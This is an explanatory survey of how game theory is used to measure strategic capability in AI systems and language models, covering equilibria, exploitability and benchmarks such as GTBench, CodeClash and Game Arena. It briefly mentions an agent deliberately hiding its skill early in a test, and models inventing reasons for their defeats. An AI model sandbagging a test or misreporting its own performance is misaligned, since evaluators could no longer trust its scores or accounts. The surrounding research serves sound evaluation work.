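# Game-theoretic measurement of strategic capability in AI systems

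## What does it mean to measure strategic capability with a game?

Game-theoretic measurement of strategic capability is a way of testing AI systems by having them play games and scoring how well they do. Strategic capability is the ability to choose actions well when the result also depends on what other goal-seeking players do, as in bidding at an auction or bluffing at cards. Answering an exam question doesn't require this ability, because the right answer is the same whoever else sits the exam. In a game, the right move can change with the opponent, so an evaluator needs a theory of what playing well means to interpret a score. Game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies such choices, provides one. Most of the systems that researchers now test this way are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

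### The parts of a game

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, define a game as a rule-based system with a measurable outcome, which an agent can affect by acting on full or partial knowledge of the situation. They adapted it from the game scholar Jesper Juul's definition, in which the player also makes an effort and cares about the result. They dropped those two conditions because a test of machine intelligence cannot assume that the player meets them.

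A game theorist describes a game by listing its players, the actions open to each, the information each has when acting, and the payoffs, which are numbers attached to every possible outcome. *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012), a primer, defines a strategy as a way to play the whole game, with a choice for every situation that the player can tell apart. In tic-tac-toe, taking the centre square is only an action, because a strategy must also fix the reply to anything the opponent might do next. In the model from Nash (1950), *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, each player has a finite list of strategies, and every combination of strategies yields a definite payment to each player. Chess and rock-paper-scissors both fit this model, though the list for chess is astronomically long. A contest between AI systems fits it too. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, by Czarnecki,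 Gidel and colleagues (2020), treats each trained program as one strategy and tabulates how the programs fare against one another.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the smallest game that shows why strategy is hard. Two players, the matcher and the mismatcher, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal it. The matcher wins a penny from the mismatcher if the coins match and loses one to the mismatcher if they differ. Each cell below gives the matcher's payoff first.

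| | Mismatcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Matcher plays tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. This is called a zero-sum game.

A matcher who always plays heads loses every round to a mismatcher who notices and plays tails. Tails is then the mismatcher's best response, the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent's strategy. Even if the matcher plays heads only 60% of the time, a mismatcher who always plays tails wins an average of 60 rounds in 100 and loses 40, a profit of a fifth of a penny per round. If the matcher plays heads with probability p, the matcher earns an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. Unless p is exactly one half, one of these is negative, and an opponent who knows p can choose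 the side that makes the matcher lose on average. The matcher can prevent this by flipping the coin, which is a mixed strategy, a rule that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities.

The same reasoning holds for the mismatcher. When both players flip fair coins, neither can gain by changing only their own strategy, and a set of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium. By flipping, the matcher guarantees an average of at least 0, and the mismatcher guarantees that the matcher gets no more than 0. The number at which the two guarantees meet is the value of the game. Without randomness they would not meet: the best that a matcher with a fixed choice can guarantee is −1, while a mismatcher with a fixed choice risks paying out +1. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixing closes this gap in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. His minimax theorem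 can be written

max over p of (min over q of u(p, q)) = min over q of (max over p of u(p, q)),

where p and q are the two players' mixed strategies and u is the first player's average payoff. For an evaluator the theorem is good news: every such game has a fixed mark to measure a player against, whoever the opponents happen to be.

Language models are predictable at this game. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six current models on a version with equal prizes, telling each that it would play once against a stranger. Half of the prompts listed one action first and half listed the other. When the models reasoned before answering, Google's Gemma 4 took the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies in the matcher's role, and Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did so in 348 to 355 of 360. Averaged over the prompts, each action came up about half the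 time, which looks like perfect mixing, but an opponent who knew the order of the list would have won nearly every round. This habit does no harm in a single game against a stranger who doesn't know the order. But thousands of users may have the same model play for them, so an opponent can learn its habits by playing against one user's copy and use them to beat the others.

Correct frequencies can also hide a regular pattern over time. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had older open models play 50 rounds against copies of themselves. When the software was set to always output the most likely word, two copies of Llama-3-70B settled into alternating heads and tails in step. Each copy played heads in exactly half the rounds, as the equilibrium requires, but the matcher won all 50. The case is extreme because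 that setting removes all randomness, but it shows that a player can balance its actions and still be predictable.

### Information, numbers and roles

In chess, both players see the whole board, which is called perfect information. Battleships is a game of imperfect information because each player hides a fleet. Schaul and colleagues point out that a chess player can react to the position on the board, while a Battleships player has to guess what is hidden and remember what earlier shots revealed. Imperfect information can also make randomness necessary. In a finite two-player zero-sum game of perfect information, some fixed strategy guarantees the value of the game, so perfect chess requires no randomness. Matching pennies does require it, because neither player sees the other's choice before making their own.

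Nash equilibrium also covers games with more than two players, such as Monopoly, and games whose payoffs do not add up to zero. However, the guarantee that comes with the value of a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, does not carry over to these games. In a three-player game, two players can change their play together and leave the third worse off, even if the third has done nothing wrong.

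Roles can also differ. In rock-paper-scissors, both sides have the same actions and the same information. In Werewolf, a party game, a few hidden werewolves know who their partners are and try to avoid discovery, while the villagers know only their own identity and try to vote the werewolves out. This makes Werewolf an asymmetric-role game, and part of any result may be role bias, the advantage the rules give one role regardless of who plays it. Chess has a mild role bias because White moves first. Czarnecki and colleagues deal with it as chess tournaments do, by counting one game on each side.

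### Ability, willingness and knowledge

A model may lose a game because it can't work out a good strategy, because it isn't trying to win, or because the game is new to it while its rival has learned from extensive writing about it. The score reflects ability, willingness and knowledge together, so an evaluator who wants to measure ability has to control for the other two.

Of the three, knowledge is the easiest to mistake for ability. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested for this by removing the games' names. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered perfectly on textbook games. On newly generated zero-sum payoff tables with no story attached, it came close to an equilibrium in 34% of games with two actions per side, 18% with three and 2% with five, even counting the best of four attempts. A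 crude rule, picking the single action whose worst outcome is least bad, succeeded in 72%, 74% and 28%. The model had evidently learned the answers to famous games without learning a method for finding them. The answer format can also lower such scores. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, returned usable answers only 8% of the time, so Nie and colleagues did not treat its near-zero score as a measure of its reasoning.

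Strategic ability has two parts, choosing a good strategy and carrying it out. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found that models could work out the right mixture and then fail to follow it. Even when told to answer "1" with a probability of 49%, models answered "0" nearly every time. A year later, Foster found the same weakness in newer models, but all six followed prescribed probabilities closely when given a tool that returns random numbers. The average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. Whether a model can play a mixed strategy therefore depends partly on which tools the tester lets it use.

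Willingness is harder to isolate, because an unwilling player and an incapable one may make identical moves. The prisoner's dilemma helps because its arithmetic is too easy to be the obstacle. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting scores higher in any one round whatever the other player does. The researchers told the models to maximise their own payoff and included the equilibrium in the prompt. Three models of 32 to 72 billion parameters, answering without step-by-step reasoning, still cooperated in every round. When the researchers renamed the actions Circle and Square, and dropped the game's name and the hint about its equilibrium, cooperation by the first player fell to between 36% and 52%. Removing the hint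 alone had changed little, and so had removing the name, which leaves the words "cooperate" and "defect" as the cause.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that a tendency triggered by certain words, not a lack of competence, suppresses equilibrium play. Their other results fit that conclusion less well. On 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels, which lacked the trigger words, the best of their four models still came near an equilibrium in only 42% of games, and Llama-3-70B in none. It is also not obvious that cooperating was a failure, since it earned each player 150 points over 50 rounds, compared with 50 for steady defection. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, count the repeated prisoner's dilemma among the games that language models play particularly well, so whether models are judged to play a game well depends on the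 models tested and the standard applied.

A tester can shift willingness unintentionally. *When Personas Override Payoffs* (2026) reports that, in four-agent games, giving the agents role-based identities changed how often they reached an equilibrium by up to 90 percentage points, even though every agent had full information about the payoffs. A player might also hold back on purpose. Schaul and colleagues assume that an agent wants the reward on offer. They noticed that a test which scores improvement would favour the agent that best hid its skill in the early rounds, so they proposed letting the agent make an irreversible choice of when practice ends and scoring begins.

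Wins are therefore stronger evidence about capability than losses. A player that keeps winning against competent opponents must have ability or knowledge of the game, whatever the source, but a player can lose because it lacks ability, lacks knowledge or isn't trying to win. Czarnecki and colleagues note that every game has strategies that aim to lose, and that losing is often easier than winning.

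### Three standards of comparison

An evaluator can compare a player with perfect play, with other players, or with an opponent built to beat it.

To compare a player with perfect play, the evaluator computes an equilibrium and measures how far short of it the player falls. Nie and colleagues could do this exactly because linear programming, a standard optimisation method, solves small zero-sum games. The usual measure is exploitability, which is how much the player loses, relative to the value of the game, against a best response. When a game is too large to solve, evaluators more often have players compete against one another and rank them by their results, for example with the Elo ratings used in chess. Schaul and colleagues think such a relative measure may describe an agent more richly than a single absolute number, but less objectively, because it depends on which other players took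 part.

Building an opponent requires only a record of the player's choices. Foster randomly split each model's replies into two halves, used one to find the most profitable action against the model, and tested that action on the other, so that the opponent could not profit from chance patterns in the sample. Across games with equal and unequal prizes, where the models could use the random-number tool, this opponent earned about 4 to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. It gained nothing measurable against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

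These comparisons can give different answers about the same player. For example, a matcher who strictly alternates heads and tails averages 0 against a perfect opponent, who flips a fair coin, and a perfect matcher would get the same score. The alternator wins every round against opponents who expect it to repeat its last move, so it would finish near the top of a league full of them. But an opponent designed from its past moves beats it every round. A player who flips a fair coin can't be exploited, but it averages 0 even against an opponent who always plays heads. In a league where the other players exploit that opponent, the fair-coin player would finish in the middle.

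Strong programs for complex games have had this kind of hidden weakness. Czarnecki and colleagues cite the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, and the specialised "exploiter" opponents that DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. An evaluator learns less from failing to find such an opponent than from finding one, because a better search might still succeed.

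## Which games have been used to test AI systems?

For decades, researchers tested game-playing programs mainly against human champions. A team picked one famous game, built a system to play it and arranged a match. Later tests have used many games at once, games that nobody could prepare for, and leagues in which language models play one another.

### Programs built for one game

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviews the best-known matches between humans and machines. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program developed by Gerald Tesauro at IBM, played over a hundred games against some of the world's best players in 1991 and 1992. Its last version lost a 40-game series to a former world champion by a single point. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ a year later. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat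 Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go in 2016. AlphaStar beat two StarCraft II professionals in private matches and had reached the game's Grandmaster level by the end of 2019 (Volz and Naujoks, 2020, *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*). *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds two systems for games with hidden information: Libratus, which played poker at a superhuman level, and Cicero, which reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in ordinary language.

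Each of these systems relied heavily on its builders' knowledge of the game. Deep Blue used specialised hardware to search possible continuations, scored positions with rules that human experts wrote, and looked up openings and endgames in a database. AlphaGo also searched, but it learned from professional games and from playing against itself. A victory therefore showed that a team with enough expertise and computing power could build a machine to win at that game.

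A program's success at one game shows much less about its strategic ability in general than about its skill at that game. Canaan and colleagues borrow a point from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that people infer competence from performance. A person who plays Go better than anyone else can surely also play on a smaller board or lose on purpose, and is probably passable at chess. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that most game-playing programs can't make such transfers without further training. Schaul and colleagues recall that researchers once expected serious progress at chess to yield techniques for real-world problems, and conclude that it did not.

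Volz and Naujoks argue that a champion-beating system usually combines several components, so a win doesn't show which of them mattered. Rerunning the system with one component removed costs too much, and often no other system of similar strength exists for comparison. They suggest choosing an ability to test, such as predicting an opponent, and then several tasks that have only that ability in common. A system that does well on all of them is more likely to have the ability.

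### Games that nobody could prepare for

Another remedy is to keep the game secret until the program is finished. In the Stanford General Game Playing Competition, programs have to play games they haven't seen before, using rules written in a formal game description language, so their programmers can't supply an opening book. Schaul and colleagues objected that the language was biased towards board games and covered only games of perfect information, and that the contest favoured reasoning over learning because every program received the complete rules.

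They wanted a measure of general ability rather than another contest, and they began with a definition of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter:

Υ(π) = sum over μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V_μ(π).

Here π is the agent, E is a set of environments, V_μ(π) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's complexity in bits. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. In the original definition, E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. No algorithm can compute that length in general, so nobody can calculate the score.

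Schaul and colleagues made the definition usable by restricting E to games that always end and have bounded scores. They replaced K with the length of the game's description plus the logarithm of its running time. The tester draws games at random, favoring simple ones, and averages the agent's results, so the estimate improves as the test runs longer. They argue that the interesting games would determine the ranking even if most random games were pointless, because every agent fails the impossible games and every minimally competent agent solves the trivial ones.

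The same game could still count heavily in one description language and hardly at all in another, because each extra bit of description halves its weight. Tic-tac-toe, for example, takes two pages in the Stanford language and six lines in Ludi, a language specialised for board games.

Language models are now used to build general game-playing programs. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) uses a language model to turn a game's rules into a program, which a conventional search algorithm then uses to plan. This method beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in all 200 games of Connect Four and all 200 of backgammon. Three of the Connect Four wins and all of the backgammon wins were forfeits, so the backgammon score doesn't show which system chose better moves. General programs can also be much weaker than programs built for one game. In *Modular Discovery of General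 Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a program that combines search with heuristics scored 32 to 41% against a dedicated Othello engine, 5 to 7% against the chess engine Stockfish, and about 1% or less against a checkers engine.

### Can a match between a human and a machine be fair?

In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI Five played Dota 2 against human teams. It received the health and attack strength of every unit in sight as a list of numbers, while a human has to click on each unit to see them. A writer for the magazine Motherboard called its advantages "basically cheating". AlphaStar at first observed the whole StarCraft map at once, apart from areas hidden by the game's fog of war. Its developers then made it move a camera around the map as a human does, and it lost its next match, a live one, to a professional it had beaten in private. A single match can't establish that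 the camera caused the defeat, but it shows how much the interface can affect a result.

Canaan and colleagues sort complaints about unfair matches between humans and machines into seven dimensions: what each side perceives, which actions it can take, how much it has practised, what recorded knowledge it can draw on, how much computing it does, whether nerves and fatigue affect it, and how much it knows about the world outside the game. The last usually favours humans, who can guess that coins are worth collecting and fires worth avoiding. When people play each other, most of these differences count as skill. Chess fans admire a player who has studied more openings or stays calmer, but they may object when a machine has the same advantages.

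Canaan and colleagues argue that no match between a human and a machine can be fair on every dimension. If the human may use the machine's aids, for example by consulting opening tables and trying out moves on spare boards, it is hard to say where the aids should stop. In the extreme case, the human is given the whole program, and the same algorithm picks the moves for both sides. If the machine must instead give up its unfair techniques, a strict critic could forbid everything it does, because all of it is calculation of some sort. They conclude that only a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could compete on completely fair terms, and that no single game can demonstrate human-level intelligence.

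Haomiao Huang defended AlphaStar by arguing that fairness doesn't matter if the aim is to solve practical problems. On this view, if AlphaStar wins by controlling many units with inhuman precision, it has found a strategy that uses its real strengths. Canaan and colleagues partly agree, and they don't regard unfair contests as worthless. Their argument is a convincing objection to inferring human-level intelligence from a won match, but not to the narrower claim that a system with a stated interface and amount of computing power beats strong humans at a game.

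Contests between language models avoid part of the problem, because both sides can play through the same harness, the software that describes the game to a model, reads its answers and enforces the rules. Both models then get the same kind of information and have the same moves available, though they still differ in their training data and in how much computing they use.

### GTBench and what has changed since

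*GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on ten small games: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Breakthrough, Nim, Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice, a blind auction, a negotiation, the dice game Pig and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It classified the games by whether they have full or hidden information, whether they involve chance, and whether play is static or dynamic. The classification was meant to show where models fail, which an overall average would hide.

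Most of the time the opponent was Monte Carlo tree search, a conventional algorithm that tries out moves by simulating many continuations. Each pairing played 50 matches, and each side went first in half of them. The score was

(own points − opponent's points) / (own points + opponent's points),

which runs from −1 for losing everything to +1 for winning everything. In a zero-sum game a win earned one point and a draw half a point each.

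In the four games with full information and no chance (tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Breakthrough and Nim), every model scored about −1 against tree search, including GPT-4 with or without prompts to reason step by step. This is a striking failure at tic-tac-toe, where a careful player can always draw. In most of the other games the models scored close to 0, and GPT-4 did better than tree search at Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker. Duan and colleagues describe the models as competitive in these other games. That may be generous, because luck narrows the gap between unequal players' results, so a score near 0 can hide a real difference in skill.

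In a manual review of 157 of GPT-4's turns, the most common error, at 45%, was a reasonable plan followed by a move that didn't carry it out. In one game of Breakthrough, for example, GPT-4 decided to fend off a frontal attack but moved pieces at the rear that couldn't stop it. In a third of the errors, GPT-4 failed to notice an immediate win or loss.

Two years later, Rada and Lisý rebuilt and extended the benchmark in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) and found that much of this weakness had gone. They had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 play 100 games of tic-tac-toe each against a perfect opponent. Gemini drew all 100, GPT-5.4 drew 96 and GLM-5.2 drew 91. At Nim, each model won 50 of 100 games against perfect play, which is the best possible result because the second player can force a win from the starting position and each model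 moved second in half the games. Against tree search with the same number of simulations as in GTBench, each won between 86 and 100 of 100 games of Nim.

In Connect Four, the same three models beat an opponent that moved at random in every game, but none of them won any of its ten games against tree search. They lost after making about ten moves on average, while a perfectly played game lasts at least 20 moves per side. Rada and Lisý think Nim is easier because a short calculation on the pile sizes gives the right move, whereas spatial games require a player to notice threats and forks on the board. The tree search ran 5,000 simulations, five times as many as in GTBench, and with only ten games per model, the true win rate could be as high as 28%. OpenAI's later GPT-6 models were not tested.

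All ten of GTBench's games are widely known, so a model's training data may include explanations of how to play them. *GENSTRAT* (2026) addresses this by generating new games.

### CodeClash: writing a program that plays

A language model can also compete by writing a program to play on its behalf. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models this way in six arenas, including poker, tank combat and BattleSnake, a survival game on a grid. A tournament between two models lasts 15 rounds. In each round, both models spend up to 30 turns editing their code, and then the programs compete. The models receive the logs before they edit again. They remember nothing between rounds except what they have written into their own files, and they can't see the opponent's code. Each pair of models played ten tournaments in each arena, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds.

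Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished first overall, with an Elo rating of 1389, ahead of GPT-5 on 1360 and o3 on 1343. The order varied between arenas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led GPT-5 by 442 points at Core War, in which programs battle inside a simulated computer's memory, but trailed it by 351 at poker. A 400-point Elo gap means the higher-rated player has ten-to-one odds of winning. An overall ranking depends heavily on which arenas the tester includes.

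Yang and colleagues also argue that models adapt poorly to failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all its rounds but less than a third of those right after a loss, and o3 dropped from 65% to 26%. Some of this drop would occur even if the models adapted well, because a model loses more often to stronger opponents and faces the same opponent again in the next round. Better evidence is that even top models invented reasons for their defeats or changed their code without checking that the change helped.

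In a further experiment, three models could read their opponent's program from the previous round of Core War. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 99.3% of rounds and GPT-5 in only 12.8%, yet GPT-5 won 74.6% of its rounds and Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 53.2%. Seeing an opponent's program is evidently not enough, since a model must also work out a reply and turn it into code. A weak result could reflect trouble with either step. Human programmers remained ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against an expert's program, and no model beat every opponent on either of two ladders of human-written programs.

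*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each model one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, including any practice against existing programs. Ten models made five attempts each, and the resulting 50 programs played against one another, nine competitive human-written programs and three simple demonstration programs. Scores are set so that the weakest demonstration program gets 0 and the strongest human-written program gets 100, which allows models to be compared with these programs as well as with each other. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 practically tied for first place among the models.

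### STAR: slow reasoning against fast decisions

Volz and Naujoks warned that a contest with one time limit reveals little about how the same players would do with another. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR, a wargame designed to test language models both with and without time pressure. Two models command identical armies on a map of 15 by 15 hexagons. Forests and hills slow movement and protect defenders, and each side knows only about the enemy units within its view. The turn-based mode sets no limit on thinking time, while in the real-time mode the game continues as the models think.

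Fourteen models played the turn-based mode, and Kimi-K2-Thinking, which reasons at length before acting, won every match. In real time it ranked 17th of 18 models, with a win rate of 21%. Two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B show the trade-off between reasoning and speed more clearly. The reasoning version won 50% of its turn-based matches and the faster version won 23%, but in real time the reasoning version won 42% and the faster version won 73%. Li and colleagues counted 492 moves and commands per game from the faster version and 95 from the reasoning version.

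The two modes aren't perfectly comparable because they had different sets of opponents. Real-time scores also depend on the hardware running the model, which affects its speed. GLM-4.6 came fourth in the turn-based mode and first in real time, which Li and colleagues partly attribute to highly optimised servers.

Li and colleagues modified the Elo system so that a winner gains more for finishing quickly and keeping its units alive. This widens the gaps between models, but it rewards something other than winning, and a cautious player might sensibly accept a slow victory. In both modes, however, the adjusted ratings rank the models in the same order as plain win rates.

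### Kaggle Game Arena

In August 2025, Google launched Game Arena on Kaggle, its platform for data-science competitions. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* presents it as an answer to three problems with other tests: models may remember the answers to fixed questions, scores near 100% no longer separate the best models, and human judges are subjective. In a game, the rules decide who won, and the test gets harder as the opponents improve. Eight models played in a knockout chess exhibition at the launch, but Google planned to base the ranking on more than a hundred matches between each pair of models. Google also published the code of the games and harnesses, which matters because its own models compete. It has since added poker and the hidden-role game Werewolf.

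The table sets these tests side by side.

| Game and system or test | Information | Roles | Metric | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Deep Blue) | Perfect | Equal except for first move | Match score | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| Go (AlphaGo) | Perfect | Equal except for first move | Match score | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| Poker (Libratus) | Imperfect | Equal when players swap seats | Chips won | Superhuman play |
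| StarCraft II (AlphaStar) | Imperfect | Same goal; factions can differ | Matches and league rank | Grandmaster level |
| Diplomacy (Cicero) | Imperfect; private talks | Seven countries | Results against humans | Human-level play |
| Ten small games (GTBench) | Both kinds | Mostly equal | Relative score, −1 to +1 | About −1 against tree search in four games without chance or hidden information |
| Six programming arenas (CodeClash) | Varies; rival's code hidden | Equal | Elo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 first overall, fourth at poker |
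| Hexagon wargame (STAR) | Imperfect | Identical armies | Win rate and adjusted Elo | Best turn-based model 17th of 18 in real time |
| Chess, poker, Werewolf (Game Arena) | Perfect in chess only | Hidden roles in Werewolf | A different one for each game | Gemini 3 Pro Preview first at chess |

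## Why are zero-sum games preferred, and what do they miss?

Most of the tests described so far are contests that one side wins and the other loses. Two-player zero-sum games have the clearest theory of good play, so their scores are easier to interpret than those from other games. But these games leave out everything players can achieve by working together.

### The case for two-player zero-sum games

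The goal of a two-player zero-sum game is unambiguous. A concession helps only the opponent, so a player trying to win has no reason to be generous.

Two-player zero-sum games also have a clear standard of good play. By the minimax theorem, every equilibrium gives the same average result, called the value of the game. Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable. If two laboratories solve the same game separately and find different equilibria, one laboratory's strategy for the first player and the other's strategy for the second also form an equilibrium. The first strategy guarantees the first player at least the value, and the second guarantees that the first player gets no more, so neither side can gain by changing.

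Many programs learn by self-play, practising against copies of themselves. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright (2023) explain that a program that reaches an equilibrium this way in a two-player zero-sum game is guaranteed at least the game's value against any later opponent. Equilibrium play doesn't beat weak opponents by the largest possible margin, but it often beats people anyway because they stray so far from equilibrium in complex games, according to *Securing Equal Share* (2024).

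The opponent also supplies the difficulty, which rises as the field improves, as Google pointed out when it launched Game Arena.

### Is a cooperating model weak or well-disposed?

Each of these advantages can disappear in a general-sum game, in which both sides can gain or lose together. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the players know that they will play ten rounds, in theory they should defect in every one, by an argument called backward induction. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both players defect then. Cooperating in round nine therefore can't encourage the other player to cooperate in round ten, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

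The table shows how many points four simple strategies earn over ten rounds. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

| Strategy | Against constant defection | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 14 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Cooperate until round ten, then defect | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 30 | 30 |

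Constant defection, which theory recommends, comes first in two columns and last in the other. Better players don't necessarily make the game harder either, since a partner who can sustain cooperation raises everyone's score. *LLMsPark* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) ranks 15 models on classic games and treats higher scores as a sign of stronger strategic ability. In a game like this one, a high score may only show that the model had generous partners.

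A low score is no easier to interpret. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, so it evidently understood what the end of the game meant. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar experiments.

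Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, and their written reasoning mentions fairness even at the end of the game. But he can't rule out that they don't apply backward induction to these decisions. A tester could investigate by asking the same model to advise a player who cares only about points. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal but didn't do so at scale. GPT-5 Nano's constant defection is ambiguous too. It might come from backward induction or from a fixed habit that would earn 14 points against tit-for-tat when 32 were available.

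### Two equilibria in a stag hunt

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, used these payoffs:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 8, 8 | 0, 7 |
| Hunt hare | 7, 0 | 5, 5 |

Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium that gives each of them 8, and both hunting hare is an equilibrium that gives each of them 5. The strategies aren't interchangeable, because a player who hunts stag while the other hunts hare gets nothing. The equilibrium selection problem is the question of which equilibrium the players should expect.

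Both equilibria are natural answers. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning it pays both players more. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, meaning roughly that hare is the better choice for someone who has no idea what the partner will do. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 8p on average and hunting hare earns 7p + 5(1 − p), so stag is better only when p is above 5/6, or about 83%. If a shared stag is worth 20 instead, the threshold falls to about 28%, and the stag equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

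A competent player could therefore choose either action in the original version, depending on its beliefs about its partner and its attitude to risk. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) analyses a similar game mathematically. In large populations of learning agents, sufficiently risk-averse agents settle on the safe equilibrium and sufficiently risk-seeking agents settle on the higher-payoff equilibrium. Two models that choose differently for this reason differ in their attitude to risk, but not necessarily in skill.

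The problem also affects ratings. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rating for general-sum games that nobody can distort by entering many copies of the same player. Earlier ratings with this property relied on a Nash equilibrium and worked only for two-player zero-sum games. The new method uses a hypothetical mediator who recommends actions to all the players, chosen so that players lose as much as possible by ignoring them. It then rates each action by how much a player would lose by always taking it instead. In the stag hunt above, the mediator would recommend stag to both players five times in six and hare otherwise. A player who always hunted hare would lose 5/6 of a point on average, and so would one who always hunted stag, so the two actions tie. The method produces a unique set of ratings, but it doesn't determine which equilibrium a good player should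 aim for.

### Why a third player breaks the guarantees

Payoffs that sum to zero don't help much once a third player joins. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) describes how any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if the tester adds a dummy player who makes no choices and whose payoff offsets the other two players' total. In the prisoner's dilemma, the dummy would lose 6 points when both players cooperate and 2 when both defect. The payoffs would then sum to zero, but the two real players would face the same dilemma as before.

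Alliances arise even without a dummy player. In MacQueen and Wright's example, one player chooses to relax or defend, and each of the other two attacks either that player or the other attacker. In one equilibrium, the first player relaxes, the other two attack each other, and everyone gets 0. If only one attacker switches to the relaxed player, it loses to the other attacker what it gains. If both switch, each gains a point and the relaxed player loses two, despite having followed an equilibrium strategy.

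*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) shows that forming an alliance can itself be a dilemma. In its game Matching, three players each pick one of two actions. If all three match, they share a prize equally. If one differs, that player gets nothing and the other two take half each. When one player always repeats the same action, the other two would do best to switch together, but whoever switches alone gets nothing. Learning programs almost always ended up copying the player who never switched, for a third of the prize each.

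Hughes and colleagues then generated 1,000 simple three-player games with a constant total payoff. In 54% of them, a stubborn player could create a dilemma of this kind for the other two. The figure depends on how they generated the games, and a game counted if even one stubborn strategy created the dilemma. Still, such dilemmas don't seem to be confined to a few contrived examples.

A third player can also decide a contest without being able to win it. *Player preferences in N-player games* (2018) defines a kingmaker as a player who has no winning move but whose action determines which of the others wins. A victory may then reflect the kingmaker's whim or the winner's skill at making friends earlier, and we can't tell which from the final result alone.

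Some many-player games largely escape these problems. Pluribus, a poker program, beat professionals at six-player tables without any theoretical guarantee. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) suggests this is because poker players often fold until only two remain and the rules forbid collusion. In Diplomacy, by contrast, alliances are crucial and two-player situations are rare. An evaluator therefore has to consider both the number of players and how much they can help or harm one another.

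### What strict opposition cannot show

The strongest argument against relying on zero-sum tests is that they exclude whole kinds of strategic ability. Bargaining and trust are pointless in a two-player zero-sum game because any deal that helps one side hurts the other. A player can also guarantee the value of the game without understanding the opponent. Hughes and colleagues regard this as a serious limitation, because human intelligence arguably depends on the ability to respond to many different partners.

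Zero-sum games also miss the value of commitment. In matching pennies, a player who reveals a choice in advance loses. In the stag hunt, a player who visibly sets off after the stag gives the partner a reason to join, because joining scores 8 and hunting hare scores 7. Each player then gets three points more than in the equilibrium where both hunt hare. In a zero-sum game against a competent opponent, commitment can never get a player more than the value they could already guarantee.

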